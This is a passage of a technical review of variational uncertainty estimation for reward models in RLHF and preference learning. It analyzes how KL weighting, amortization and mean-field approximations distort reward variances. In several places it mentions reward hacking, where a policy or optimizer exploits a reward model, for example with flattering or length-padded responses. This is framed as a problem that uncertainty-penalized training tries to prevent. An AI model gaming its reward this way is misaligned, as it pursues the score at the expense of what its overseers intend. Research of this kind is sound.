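AVA's extra terms may still be useful. With them, a small reward model based on GPT-2 picked the preferred response in 72.4% of helpfulness comparisons, against 69.4% for a standard Bradley-Terry model. Without the prior and the Bellman term, its accuracy was 68.9%. But the benefit is to the mean reward. A penalty built on AVA's variance would grow with response length even if the model were no more uncertain about long responses. If token rewards are independent with a standard deviation of 0.7, their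 sum has a standard deviation of 7 for a response of 100 tokens and 14 for one of 400.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, where a supervisor interrupts an agent that is doing badly. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, but all of them share one reward encoder. For comparisons and ratings, MAVRL draws a reward for every step from q, adds the rewards along each trajectory and uses the totals to compute the likelihood of the judgement. σ therefore affects how well the model explains the data, which it did not in AVRIL. The likelihoods for demonstrations and stops still depend on Q-values. Baur and colleagues report that these two kinds of feedback need a nonzero weight on the Bellman term, as one would expect if only that term connects them to the encoder.

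The variance maps from Baur and colleagues' gridworlds look sensible. Demonstrations gave low uncertainty along the expert's path and left large regions undetermined, while comparisons covered more of the grid. Baur and colleagues then trained policies on the reward estimate, without penalizing variance, and measured the true return. They also compared their approach with a slower method based on Markov chain Monte Carlo.

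### Distributions over preferences, factors and features

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the distribution on a different quantity. Their model, ICRM, reads a few example comparisons in its prompt and adapts its judgements to the standard that the examples imply, without retraining. For each response it outputs a utility u and a confidence score s. For a pair A and B, it then forms a Beta distribution over the probability that A is the preferred response, with mean m and concentration τ:

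m = sigmoid(u_A − u_B)

τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1, where softplus(t) = log(1 + e^t)

Starting from a uniform prior, a Beta distribution's concentration τ is 2, and each observed vote on a pair of responses adds 1. If the mean is m, the variance is m(1 − m)/(τ + 1), so more votes make the distribution narrower at a given mean. The distribution describes the pair, whereas the penalties in the preceding section require the uncertainty of each response's reward.

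In policy training, ICRM multiplies the utility u by a confidence factor, softplus(s), to get the reward. Hong and colleagues call this a heuristic. It shrinks uncertain scores towards zero, which lowers positive scores but raises negative ones. The ranking of responses also depends on where zero lies, which comparisons cannot determine. For example, if response A has a utility of 2 and a confidence factor of 1, while B has a utility of 1 and a factor of 3, the rewards are 2 and 3, so B ranks higher. Subtracting 2 from both utilities leaves every preference probability unchanged, but the rewards become 0 and −3, so A ranks higher.

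The heuristic did no visible harm in the one setting tested. A small language model trained on mathematics problems with ICRM's reward scored 53.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 51.4% using a Bradley-Terry reward model and 50.4% using an exact answer checker. It scored 50.2% when ICRM was trained with a stronger KL weight. The two reward models had different base networks, and the comparison doesn't isolate the confidence factor, so it is hard to attribute the gain to uncertainty.

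*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents BNRM, a model that builds the reward from factors. Each response has a vector θ of non-negative activations, one per factor, and all responses share a vector Φ of non-negative factor weights. The reward is θ · Φ. An encoder on top of the language model outputs a distribution for each activation, while the distribution of Φ is the same for every response. The variational distributions are Weibull, a flexible family on the positive numbers, and the Gamma priors encourage most values to be near zero.

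Duan and colleagues assign aleatoric uncertainty to θ and epistemic uncertainty to Φ, a useful division for pessimism. If the factor weights are independent, uncertainty about them contributes Σ θ_k² · Var(Φ_k) to the variance of a response's reward when its activations are known. A response therefore has an uncertain reward if it relies on factors whose weights remain uncertain after training. The formula is a simplified version of the one for a Bayesian last layer. But BNRM's policy training uses the reward score without a variance penalty, so its reported benefits come from changing the score itself. On test items whose rejected responses are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for a standard model and 0.123 for BNRM.

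*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) infers how much each of several objectives, such as honesty and helpfulness, matters for a given prompt. It represents these weights with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of shares that sum to one, and the features of each response with a normal distribution. Another network turns the weights and features into a reward. VRM does not assign a distribution to this network, so the variance doesn't reflect errors in how it converts features to rewards.

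None of the six models subtracts a variance-based penalty from the reward that a policy maximizes.

| Model | What has a distribution | What the policy trains on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AVRIL | Reward of a state or action | Imitation, with Q-values tied to the reward |
| AVA | Reward at each token | Sum of mean rewards |
| MAVRL | Reward of a state or action | Learned reward estimate |
| ICRM | Probability that one response beats another | Utility multiplied by confidence |
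| BNRM | A response's factor activations; shared factor weights | Reward score |
| VRM | A prompt's objective weights; a response's features | Reward score |

Good policies from these models are therefore no evidence that their variances are accurate enough for pessimism. The models' objectives give some indication of whether the variances could be that accurate.

### What AVRIL's objective trains the variance to be

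The value of σ that maximizes AVRIL's objective has a closed form, though Chan and van der Schaar do not state it. The derivation below uses their published objective with a standard normal prior and assumes that σ can take its best value at each input independently of all other inputs.

Let e be the Bellman residual, the difference between Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) and the encoder's mean μ. The parts of the objective that contain σ are

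½ log σ² − ½σ² from the KL term

−(λ/2) log σ² − λe²/(2σ²) from the Bellman term

Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero and multiplying by 2σ⁴ gives

σ⁴ − (1 − λ)σ² − λe² = 0

and the positive solution is

σ² = ½ · [(1 − λ) + √((1 − λ)² + 4λe²)]

| Residual e | σ with λ = 0.5 | σ with λ = 1 | σ with λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
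| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a residual of 0.1, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 makes σ five times smaller on the same data. If the residual is exactly zero and λ is 1 or more, nothing stops σ from shrinking to zero.

The number of observations does not appear in the equation. If the same state and action occur 100 times in the data, both the KL term and the Bellman term occur 100 times, and the best σ stays where it was. (When the residuals differ between occurrences, e² is their mean square.)

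What remains measures how much the two networks disagree, and it depends on λ. The residual includes aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in what happens next. Pessimism roughly requires σ to be large where similar cases are rare and small where they are common. But a patient whose condition is inherently unpredictable could have a large σ even after thousands of similar cases, and a case that occurs only once could have a small σ if both networks happen to fit it.

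In the gridworld, σ separates visited from unvisited states because the equation applies only to inputs in the dataset. The table entry for an unvisited state either keeps its starting value or, if the KL term also covers that state, moves to the prior's standard deviation of 1. With a small residual and λ = 0.5, visited states have a σ of about 0.71. At the optimum, however, σ doesn't distinguish a state visited once from one visited a hundred times. Any finer gradation would have to come from differences in the residuals or from training that stops before the optimum.

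### Counting the prior too often

The missing count has a general cause unrelated to the Bellman equation. Suppose one unknown reward has a standard normal prior, and we observe it 100 times with independent noise of variance 1. The exact posterior variance is 1/(1 + 100) = 1/101, so the standard deviation is about 0.10.

The ELBO gives the same answer when it contains 100 log-likelihood terms and one KL term. The parts that depend on the variance v of q are

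−100 · v/2 + ½ log v − v/2

and the maximum is at v = 1/101. Now suppose that the objective counts the KL term once per observation:

−100 · v/2 + 100 · (½ log v − v/2)

The factor of 100 cancels, and the maximum is at v = 1/2. The standard deviation is now 0.71, which is seven times too large, and it would be the same after ten observations or a million. The mean is also wrong, because q shrinks the average observation halfway to zero instead of by 1%.

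More generally, if the objective gives the KL term a weight of w for each observation, then v = 1/(1 + 1/w). The exact posterior requires w = 1/n, where n is the number of observations. With any other fixed weight, the variance is right for at most one size of dataset:

| KL weight per observation | Variance with n = 100 | Variance with n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/n (exact) | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
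| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A weight of 0.001 makes the variance about ten times too small for 100 observations and ten times too large for 10,000.

AVRIL's practical objective has the KL term inside the sum over transitions, which corresponds to a weight of 1. Chan and van der Schaar start from an ELBO with only one KL term for the whole reward function, so their approximation introduces the change. AVA inherits it, with one KL term per token.

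As written, MAVRL's objective averages the log-likelihood over each feedback dataset and weights the KL term by a coefficient that Baur and colleagues tune between 0.001 and 2. In the example with one reward, moving across that range would raise the standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.82. Because of the averaging, no single coefficient can be exact when datasets differ in size. Their gridworld experiments used one demonstration and 64 comparisons, so each comparison would count 1/64 as much as the demonstration. In the experiments where every combination of feedback had the same total budget, they chose the coefficients by the resulting policy's return. This is a reasonable way to get a good mean reward, but it doesn't ensure a good variance.

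BNRM gives its two KL terms, one for θ and one for Φ, the same weight, 0.00001 in its main experiments. If its code averages the log-likelihood over comparisons, as training code usually does, the exact weight for the shared vector Φ is one divided by the number of comparisons. That is 0.000025 for the smaller training set of 40,000 and 0.0000025 for the larger one of 400,000, so the chosen weight is within a factor of four of both. But each response has its own θ, for which the exact weight is 1 under the same averaging, so the prior on θ has 100,000 times too little influence. With the prior this weak, the distribution of θ can become extremely narrow, because the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave in the reward difference and spread around a given mean difference lowers its average.

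### When one KL term per datum is correct

Variational autoencoders standardly count the KL term once per datum, which is correct because each datum has its own latent variable (the unobserved quantity being inferred). Similarly, if we measure 100 people's heights once each, there are 100 unknowns, and each needs its own prior and KL term. With the variances of the earlier example, each posterior variance is 1/2, and measuring the other 99 people more often would not reduce it for the first. If we instead measure one person 100 times, there is only one unknown, so there should be one KL term.

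VRM's latent variables are of the first kind, because the importance of honesty for one prompt and the features of one response are specific to that comparison. Liu and colleagues are therefore right to add KL terms for every pair. The resulting variance measures uncertainty about the features of that response. It leaves out uncertainty about the reward function shared by all the pairs, and more data would reduce that uncertainty.

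For language models, it is less obvious whether the reward itself belongs to one datum, because most responses occur in only one comparison. One KL term per response would be correct if the rewards of different responses were unrelated, but a reward model is useful only because judgements about one response carry over to similar ones. If 100 responses are so alike that their true rewards are practically equal, and each has one noisy rating, a posterior that accounts for the similarity has a variance of about 1/101 for each response. An objective that treats the rewards as unrelated gives 1/2. The network's mean still averages over all 100 ratings, so its random error falls as data accumulate, while the reported variance stays the same.

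Chan and van der Schaar nominally avoid this. Their prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that can correlate the rewards of similar states. But the KL term in their practical objective compares each reward separately with a standard normal distribution, which discards any such correlation.

### Posterior collapse in variational preference learning

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) give each user a latent variable. An encoder reads several comparisons by one user and outputs a normal distribution over a vector z, which summarizes that user's tastes. The reward model takes z as an input along with the prompt and response, and the policy can also be conditioned on z. One KL term per user is appropriate. The spread of z represents uncertainty about what the user likes, which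 should shrink with more comparisons from that user.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning* (March 2026) reports that this method can undergo posterior collapse, a long-known failure of variational autoencoders. The encoder outputs the prior for every user and the reward model does not use z, so the system reverts to a single reward for all users. This happens when each user supplies few comparisons and the network that computes the reward is very flexible.

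When a user has made only a few comparisons, encoding information about that user in z can improve the ELBO's likelihood term only slightly. Suppose a reward model without z already gives each of the user's actual choices a probability of 70%. Perfect knowledge of the user could improve the log-likelihood by at most −log 0.7 = 0.36 per comparison, or 1.4 for four comparisons. Encoding anything about the user adds a KL penalty, and if that penalty exceeds the gain, the ELBO is higher when z carries no information. A flexible reward network makes this outcome more likely because it can fit many of the choices from the prompt and response alone.

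Collapse would be particularly misleading for a pessimistic policy. The reward no longer depends on z, so a response gets the same reward whichever value of z is drawn. The variance of the reward and the penalty are therefore zero for every response, even though the distribution of z is as wide as the prior, which looks like great uncertainty.

The proposed remedy pairs each user with a fictitious annotator who makes the opposite choice in every comparison. The latent variables of the two should therefore mirror each other, and training uses this to guide the encoder. The remedy reduced collapse and improved preference prediction. It addresses whether z carries information, which is a weaker requirement than the distribution over z having the correct width.

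### ICRM's concentration

ICRM's objective can be solved exactly, and Hong and colleagues do so in their Theorem 3.2. For one comparison, training minimizes

−E[log z] + w · KL(Beta(mτ, (1 − m)τ) ‖ Beta(α₀, β₀))

where z is now the probability that the chosen response is the preferred one, and w is the KL weight. If m and τ can take any values, the unique best choice is

τ* = α₀ + β₀ + 1/w

m* = (α₀ + 1/w) / (α₀ + β₀ + 1/w)

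In the proof, multiplying the prior density by the likelihood factor z^(1/w) gives another Beta distribution, with parameters α₀ + 1/w and β₀. The loss equals a constant plus w times the KL divergence of the output from this distribution, so the best output is this distribution.

An ordinary Bayesian update after one vote would give a concentration of α₀ + β₀ + 1. ICRM's objective therefore counts the vote as 1/w votes. Hong and colleagues use a uniform prior, α₀ = β₀ = 1, and set w = λ/N, where N is the number of example comparisons in the prompt. Here λ is a constant, set to 0.1 in their preferred model.

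| Examples in the prompt | Equivalent votes on the pair | Best concentration τ* | Best mean m* | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 0.917 | 0.077 |
| 8 | 80 | 82 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| 16 | 160 | 162 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

The concentration depends only on the prior, λ and N, not on the pair. It grows with the number of examples at a rate the developers fix in advance. Each example adds ten votes, whether or not it is relevant to the responses being compared. Hong and colleagues note that the examples come from other prompts and are not repeated observations of the target pair.

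Disagreement between annotators doesn't change the concentration. If a share p of them prefers response A, averaging the loss over their votes and repeating the proof gives a best distribution of Beta(α₀ + p/w, β₀ + (1 − p)/w), whose concentration is again α₀ + β₀ + 1/w. With eight examples and an even split, the standard deviation is 0.055. An exact posterior would have a standard deviation of 0.22 after two evenly split votes on that pair and 0.005 after 10,000.

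Hong and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee against overoptimization, because m* stays below 1, so the utility gap cannot grow without limit. With eight examples, the best gap is log 81, or about 4.4. This limits overconfidence on the training pairs but does not bound the reward model's error on a response that an optimizer finds later.

Their experiments do show that the KL term helps ICRM follow the examples in its prompt. They reversed a fraction of the examples and checked whether ICRM reversed the same fraction of its decisions. With 32 examples, the average discrepancy was 0.25 without the KL term, 0.14 with a constant KL weight and 0.10 with the weight that falls as N grows. Because the decisions depend on m alone, these results don't test whether τ reflects the available evidence.

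### Criticism of learned second-order uncertainty

ICRM resembles evidential deep learning, a family of classifiers that use one network to output a second-order distribution, meaning a distribution over class probabilities, in a single pass. They interpret the width of this distribution as epistemic uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the usual training losses don't push the width to match the actual epistemic uncertainty.

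The training data has one label per example and no labels for how uncertain the network should be. If the loss is the expected log loss under the second-order distribution, any spread around the correct probability increases the loss, so the best distribution has zero width. A regularizer such as a KL term prevents this, but the width then depends on the regularizer's weight. The average loss also doesn't reflect how much data there is. Ten votes split 7 to 3 and 10,000 votes split 7,000 to 3,000 give the same average loss for every possible output, and therefore the same best output. A follow-up by the same researchers the next year generalized the result, finding that no loss seems to elicit honest epistemic uncertainty in the way that log loss elicits honest probabilities.

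Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, analyze a broad class of these methods in a common framework. They find that training fits the output to a fixed target, the prior's parameters plus a constant multiple of the true class probabilities, so the uncertainty doesn't vanish even with infinite data. ICRM's optimum has this form, with 1/w as the constant.

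The best reply is that these results, like the derivation for AVRIL, describe the ideal output at each input taken separately. A real network computes all its outputs from shared features, and its training stops after a finite number of steps. Inputs that resemble many training examples receive many updates in the same direction, while the output for an unusual input may stay closer to its starting value. The reported width can then vary with the amount of nearby data, even though the objective doesn't require it to. MAVRL's variance maps came from a neural encoder with shared features, and they did distinguish the expert's path from regions without demonstrations.

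This is possible, but the effect can also go the other way. Suppose the σ that optimizes the objective is 0.7 for well-covered responses. A response that training hardly affects will keep a σ near the variance head's initial value, so it will correctly look more uncertain than average if the head starts at 1.0, but safer than average if it starts at 0.3. Shared features can also do harm directly, because a response that repeats a flattering phrase may have almost the same internal representation as good training responses and therefore get almost the same σ.

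Another defense, a practical one, is that evidential methods often do well at recognizing inputs that differ from the training data. Shen and colleagues agree, and interpret the methods as detectors of unfamiliar inputs that succeed despite poor uncertainty estimates. A good detector could be enough for a pessimistic policy, since tuning k corrects errors of scale as long as the penalty is larger for the right responses. However, the usual detection tests are easier than this application because their unfamiliar inputs typically come from a different dataset. An optimizer searches for responses with high scores, and these can resemble the training data in every feature the network has learned to use.

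Shen and colleagues also find that accounting for uncertainty about the model itself makes the estimates more faithful but requires more computation. In a reward model, this means placing a distribution on something all responses share, such as the final layer's weights or BNRM's vector Φ, and counting its KL term once for the whole dataset. The variance of a response's reward can then fall as relevant comparisons accumulate.

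## Errors from amortization and from mean-field approximation

An objective that counts the prior correctly can still produce a wrong σ because of the amortization gap, the approximation gap or both. Researchers have measured both errors in image models. For the mean-field family, the approximation error has an exact formula that applies directly to rewards.

### Measuring the two gaps

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated the two errors. In a variational autoencoder of images, a decoder network generates each image x from a latent variable z, and an encoder outputs an approximate posterior q over z. If q* is the best member of the family for one image, then

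log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [log p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)]

The first bracket is the approximation gap and the second is the amortization gap, both in nats.

Cremer and colleagues found q* by optimizing a separate posterior for each image, without the encoder. They estimated log p(x) with two sampling methods that each give a lower bound, and kept the higher value. Because per-image optimization is slow, they used 1,000 training images from MNIST (handwritten digits), 1,000 from Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 100 from a simplified CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Some models used an independent normal distribution for each latent dimension. Others used a flexible family based on flows, which are invertible neural-network layers that transform a normal distribution into a more complicated one.

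| Dataset | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Independent normal | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Independent normal | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | Independent normal | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

With independent normals, amortization accounted for 48% of the total error on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10. The flexible family nearly eliminated the approximation gap on CIFAR-10 but left the amortization gap as large as before. Increasing the encoder from 200 to 500 units per layer reduced the amortization gap for independent normals from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST.

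A richer variational family can also compensate for a weak encoder. Cremer and colleagues froze a decoder trained on MNIST and trained new linear encoders for it. The amortization gap was 43.2 nats with independent normals and 12.9 with flows. The flow layers have their own trainable parameters, which help compute the approximate posterior, so gains that researchers credit to a more expressive posterior may come from better amortization.

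The approximation gaps in the table are small partly because the decoder adapts to the variational family it is trained with. The best independent normal falls 24.6 nats short of log p(x) for the MNIST decoder trained with the flexible family, but only 1.43 nats short for the decoder trained with independent normals.

### Encoders that overfit, and refinement for each input

All of these gaps are for training images. On held-out Fashion-MNIST images, Cremer and colleagues found about the same approximation gap, but the encoders overfitted. A model with a larger encoder and a model with flows assigned similar likelihoods to the held-out images, but the ELBO was significantly lower for the model with the larger encoder because its posteriors fitted new images badly.

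In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) recommend restricting the encoder so that similar inputs get similar posteriors. They did this either by adding noise to the encoder's input during training or by capping the size of its weights. One version of the noise method reduced the total gap on test images from 8.5 to 6.3 nats on MNIST and from 28.9 to 23.4 nats on a dataset of silhouettes. On OMNIGLOT, a dataset of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the gap rose slightly, from 12.0 to 12.6 nats.

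Smoothness has a drawback for pessimism because it can limit the encoder's uncertainty about unfamiliar responses. In the same paper, Shu and colleagues show that an ideal encoder trained with noise outputs a weighted average of the training examples' posterior parameters, with the most weight on the nearest examples. For a normal distribution, one of these parameters is proportional to the precision, 1/σ², so the precision for a new input always lies between the smallest and largest precision in the training set. If σ ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 on the training responses, no response can have a σ above 0.5, even if the prior's standard deviation is 1 and the response is unlike anything in the data. The theorem assumes an infinitely flexible encoder and true posteriors that belong to the variational family, so a real network could output a larger σ, but smoothing doesn't train it to do so for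 unfamiliar responses.

Another remedy is to start from the encoder's q and correct it for each input by taking gradient steps on the ELBO for that input alone. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) describes several methods that do this and introduces one that also uses the intermediate distributions the others discard. The new method trained consistently better image models.

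Margossian and Blei suggest testing the trained encoder by running a few steps of separate optimization and checking whether the ELBO improves. If it does, the encoder may not be flexible enough, although the optimizer may also have been stuck in a poor local solution. A lack of improvement is less informative, because a hard problem may need many steps before the ELBO rises.

### What carries over from images to rewards

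An image is the evidence about its own latent variable, but the evidence about a response's reward comes from people's votes. If nobody has voted on a response, its ELBO contains only the KL term, and refinement would return q to the prior, with the same mean and σ for every new response. Refinement would therefore need a model that connects a new response to the ones people have compared, for instance through shared network weights. Refinement is better suited to the per-user vector in variational preference learning, because the encoder reads that user's comparisons.

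Margossian and Blei's negative results for models such as hidden Markov models and Gaussian processes don't transfer directly either. Their encoders take an observation as input, and two identical observations can have different latent variables. A reward encoder takes the prompt and response, which identify the reward, so a flexible enough encoder could in principle output the best q for every response in a fixed dataset. It might not do so for the responses that a policy finds.

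The size of a gap in nats is also a poor measure of the error in σ. For a single reward with a normal posterior, reporting half the true σ with the correct mean produces a gap of 0.32 nats, and so does reporting the correct σ with a mean that is off by 0.8 standard deviations. Only the first error halves the penalty. In the image models, each gap is also a total over 50 latent dimensions.

The image results may understate the approximation gap for rewards. A decoder can learn to produce posteriors that fit the variational family, but the Bradley-Terry likelihood is fixed, so the posterior over rewards cannot adapt in this way. The encoders in these experiments were also tiny compared with a language model. The experiments show that amortization can be a major source of error, and that this error can be larger on new inputs, but they don't show how large it would be in a reward model.

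Another error arises if the encoder doesn't receive everything the posterior depends on. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021) call this the conditioning gap in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*. Cases with the same encoder input have to share one q, and the q that maximizes the ELBO is proportional to the exponential of their average log posterior.

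Suppose half of users want detail and half want brevity, and each user's reward for a long answer is a separate latent variable. The posterior has a mean of 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, with a variance of 0.25 in both. An encoder that reads only the answer must give both groups the same q. The variance over all users is 1.25, but the formula gives q a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25, so its σ is 0.5 when it should be 1.12. A larger encoder or a richer family would not help, because this q is already the optimum.

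### Why mean-field variances are conditional variances

Suppose the true posterior p over several rewards is normal with covariance matrix Σ, and let Λ = Σ⁻¹ be its precision matrix. A mean-field q gives each reward an independent normal distribution with variance vᵢ. Once the means match,

KL(q ‖ p) = ½ · Σᵢ (Λᵢᵢ vᵢ − log vᵢ) + constant

Setting the derivative with respect to vᵢ to zero gives vᵢ = 1/Λᵢᵢ. For a normal distribution, this is the conditional variance of reward i, the variance it would have if we knew all the other rewards. Pessimistic policy optimization needs the marginal variance Σᵢᵢ, because the other rewards are unknown. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that the mean-field variance is never larger than the marginal variance, and that it is strictly smaller for at least one reward whenever any of the rewards are correlated.

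Comparisons create exactly such correlations. Take two responses, A and B, whose rewards have independent priors with a variance of 1. Under Bradley-Terry, each vote between them adds about P(1 − P) to the precision matrix along the direction of their difference, where P is the probability that A wins. This is 0.25 if the two are evenly matched, so 36 votes add 9:

Λ = I + 9 · [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] = [[10, −9], [−9, 10]]

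Σ = (1/19) · [[10, 9], [9, 10]]

The true variance of each reward is 10/19, or 0.53, and the mean-field variance is 1/10. For the difference between the rewards, the true variance is 2/19, or 0.105, and mean-field gives 0.20. The same calculation for other numbers of votes gives:

| Votes between A and B | Variance of each reward: true | Mean-field | Variance of the difference: true | Mean-field |
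| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 36 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

Votes between A and B give no information about the common level of their rewards, so the true variance of each reward never falls below 0.5. The mean-field variance of each reward falls towards zero as votes accumulate, so mean-field understates the true variance by a factor that grows without limit. It can also overstate the variance of the difference between the rewards, but never by more than a factor of two.

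A penalty on each response's σ doesn't affect the choice between A and B, since both have the same σ. The mean-field error does harm when a third response is available. Suppose that after the 36 votes, A has a mean of 1.0. Response C has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which mean-field estimates correctly because C's reward is not correlated with any other. Subtracting one true standard deviation gives 0.27 for A and 0.40 for C, so a pessimistic policy should prefer C. With the mean-field σ, A scores 0.68, so the policy prefers A. Tuning k cannot correct this, because A has both the higher mean and the lower estimated σ.

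Actions a₁ and a₂ in Zhu and colleagues' four-action example are such a pair. With independent priors on the rewards, a mean-field approximation would give almost no uncertainty about either action's reward once n is large, even though only one comparison connects them to the other actions.

The KL divergence, the usual measure of fit, can be small even when this error is large. Margossian and Saul consider n quantities that all have the same correlation with one another. For 100 rewards with a correlation of 0.9, their formulas give a total KL divergence of only 2.9 nats, or 0.03 per reward, even though every reported standard deviation is less than a third of the true one. The total is small because shrinking the variances makes q more concentrated than p, and ignoring the correlations nearly cancels this effect by spreading q out. This is the trade-off in the paper's title.

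These proofs are for normal posteriors. Margossian and Saul also compared mean-field variances with long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs on several standard Bayesian models. Some individual variances were too large, but in every model the variances were too small on average.

### Changing the divergence

Minimizing KL(p ‖ q) instead of KL(q ‖ p) gives each reward its correct marginal variance. In the example with 36 votes, A and B would each have a variance of 0.53. But q still treats them as independent, so the variance of their difference would be 1.05, ten times the true value.

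Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that no choice of divergence avoids such a compromise. If the true posterior has correlations, an independent q can match at most one of three things: the marginal variances, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures overall spread. For normal posteriors, they rank several divergences by the size of the variances each produces. KL(q ‖ p) produces variances among the smallest and KL(p ‖ q) among the largest, with a family called Rényi divergences in between. The ranking is less dependable for non-normal posteriors, where it held for every variance in only two of five test cases.

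KL(p ‖ q) is also harder to minimize, because it requires averages over the true posterior. Margossian and colleagues obtained these averages from long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs, which would remove the speed advantage of an encoder. A reward model must represent the correlations to get both the individual variances and the variances of differences right.

### Uncertainty over weights instead of rewards

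A distribution over the network's weights can represent correlations between rewards. If the reward is linear in fixed features, r = θ · φ, and the weights θ have covariance matrix V, then the covariance between the rewards of responses A and B is φ_Aᵀ V φ_B. Even if the weights are independent, the rewards usually aren't, and two responses with identical features have identical rewards in every draw of the weights. Mean-field over weights is therefore a different assumption from mean-field over rewards.

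But it has its own failure. Suppose a reward has two features, length and formatting, and the preferred and rejected responses always differ by the same amount in both. If each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data add 9 to every entry of the precision matrix, then Λ = [[10, 9], [9, 10]].

| Change in a response | True variance of the change in reward | Mean-field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unit more of both features | 0.105 | 0.20 |
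| One unit more length, one unit less formatting | 2.00 | 0.20 |

The data determine the combined effect of length and formatting on reward, but not the separate effect of each. If a policy makes responses longer while removing their formatting, the change in reward depends on those separate effects. The true standard deviation of that change is 1.41, but the mean-field approximation gives 0.45, the same as for the combination seen in training. Optimization can easily break a correlation that held throughout the training data, and the penalty is then too small.

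In a neural network, a mean-field approximation over the weights can also understate uncertainty between groups of data. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. If two points lie on a straight line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, then at any point on the line closer to the origin than both, the network's output variance is at most the sum of its variances at the two points. A network that is nearly certain at two clusters of data placed this way must therefore be nearly certain in that region between them too.

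If the first layer's weights are fixed and the output weights are independent, the variance of the output is a constant plus a sum of terms Var(wᵢ) · aᵢ², where aᵢ is the activation of hidden unit i. Each term is a convex function of the input, so along a line between two inputs, the variance cannot be higher in the middle than at both ends. Correlations between the output weights would add terms that can be negative, which would allow the variance to rise in the middle. The restriction comes from the variational family, so changing the prior or the optimizer cannot remove it.

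### Does depth solve the problem?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, reply that the mean-field assumption matters much less in deep networks. Multiplying three layers of independent random weights gives a matrix whose entries can all be correlated with one another. They prove that, under mild conditions, a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can come arbitrarily close to any posterior over its predictions. They also sampled the weight posteriors of small networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate Markov chain method. In shallow networks, a normal distribution with independent weights fitted a single peak of the posterior much worse than a normal distribution with correlated weights, but in deeper networks this disadvantage almost disappeared.

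Their evidence from large image classifiers is more mixed. On ImageNet, independent and correlated approximations had similar accuracy. In two of the three comparisons, however, the expected calibration error was at least twice as large with independent weights (0.046 against 0.020, and 0.057 against 0.028). In the third it was smaller (0.029 against 0.080), but the two models also differed in training method.

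Foong and colleagues agree that the family is rich enough with two hidden layers, and prove that it can match any continuous mean and variance functions. But they object that maximizing the ELBO doesn't find the good approximations. They compared mean-field networks with exact inference in the corresponding infinitely wide network. Between two clusters of data, the mean-field standard deviations were often ten times too small, and adding layers didn't help. Even when they started training from an approximation with the right uncertainty, maximizing the ELBO removed that uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that variational training finds a good posterior.

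A later response, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), shows that a three-layer mean-field network can have substantial uncertainty between clusters, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives. That experiment varied the balance between the prior and the data, whereas Foong and colleagues kept the standard balance, so both results can be right. Depth removes the restriction on what the mean-field family can represent, but how much uncertainty the trained network has still depends on the objective and its tuning.

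Foong and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty was good enough to base decisions on. They labelled 50 examples from a ship propulsion dataset one at a time, choosing the one with the highest predicted variance each time. The table gives each model's prediction error afterwards, on a scale where always predicting the average would score about 1.

| Model | Examples chosen by variance | Examples chosen at random |
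| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact inference, one hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Exact inference, four hidden layers | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |

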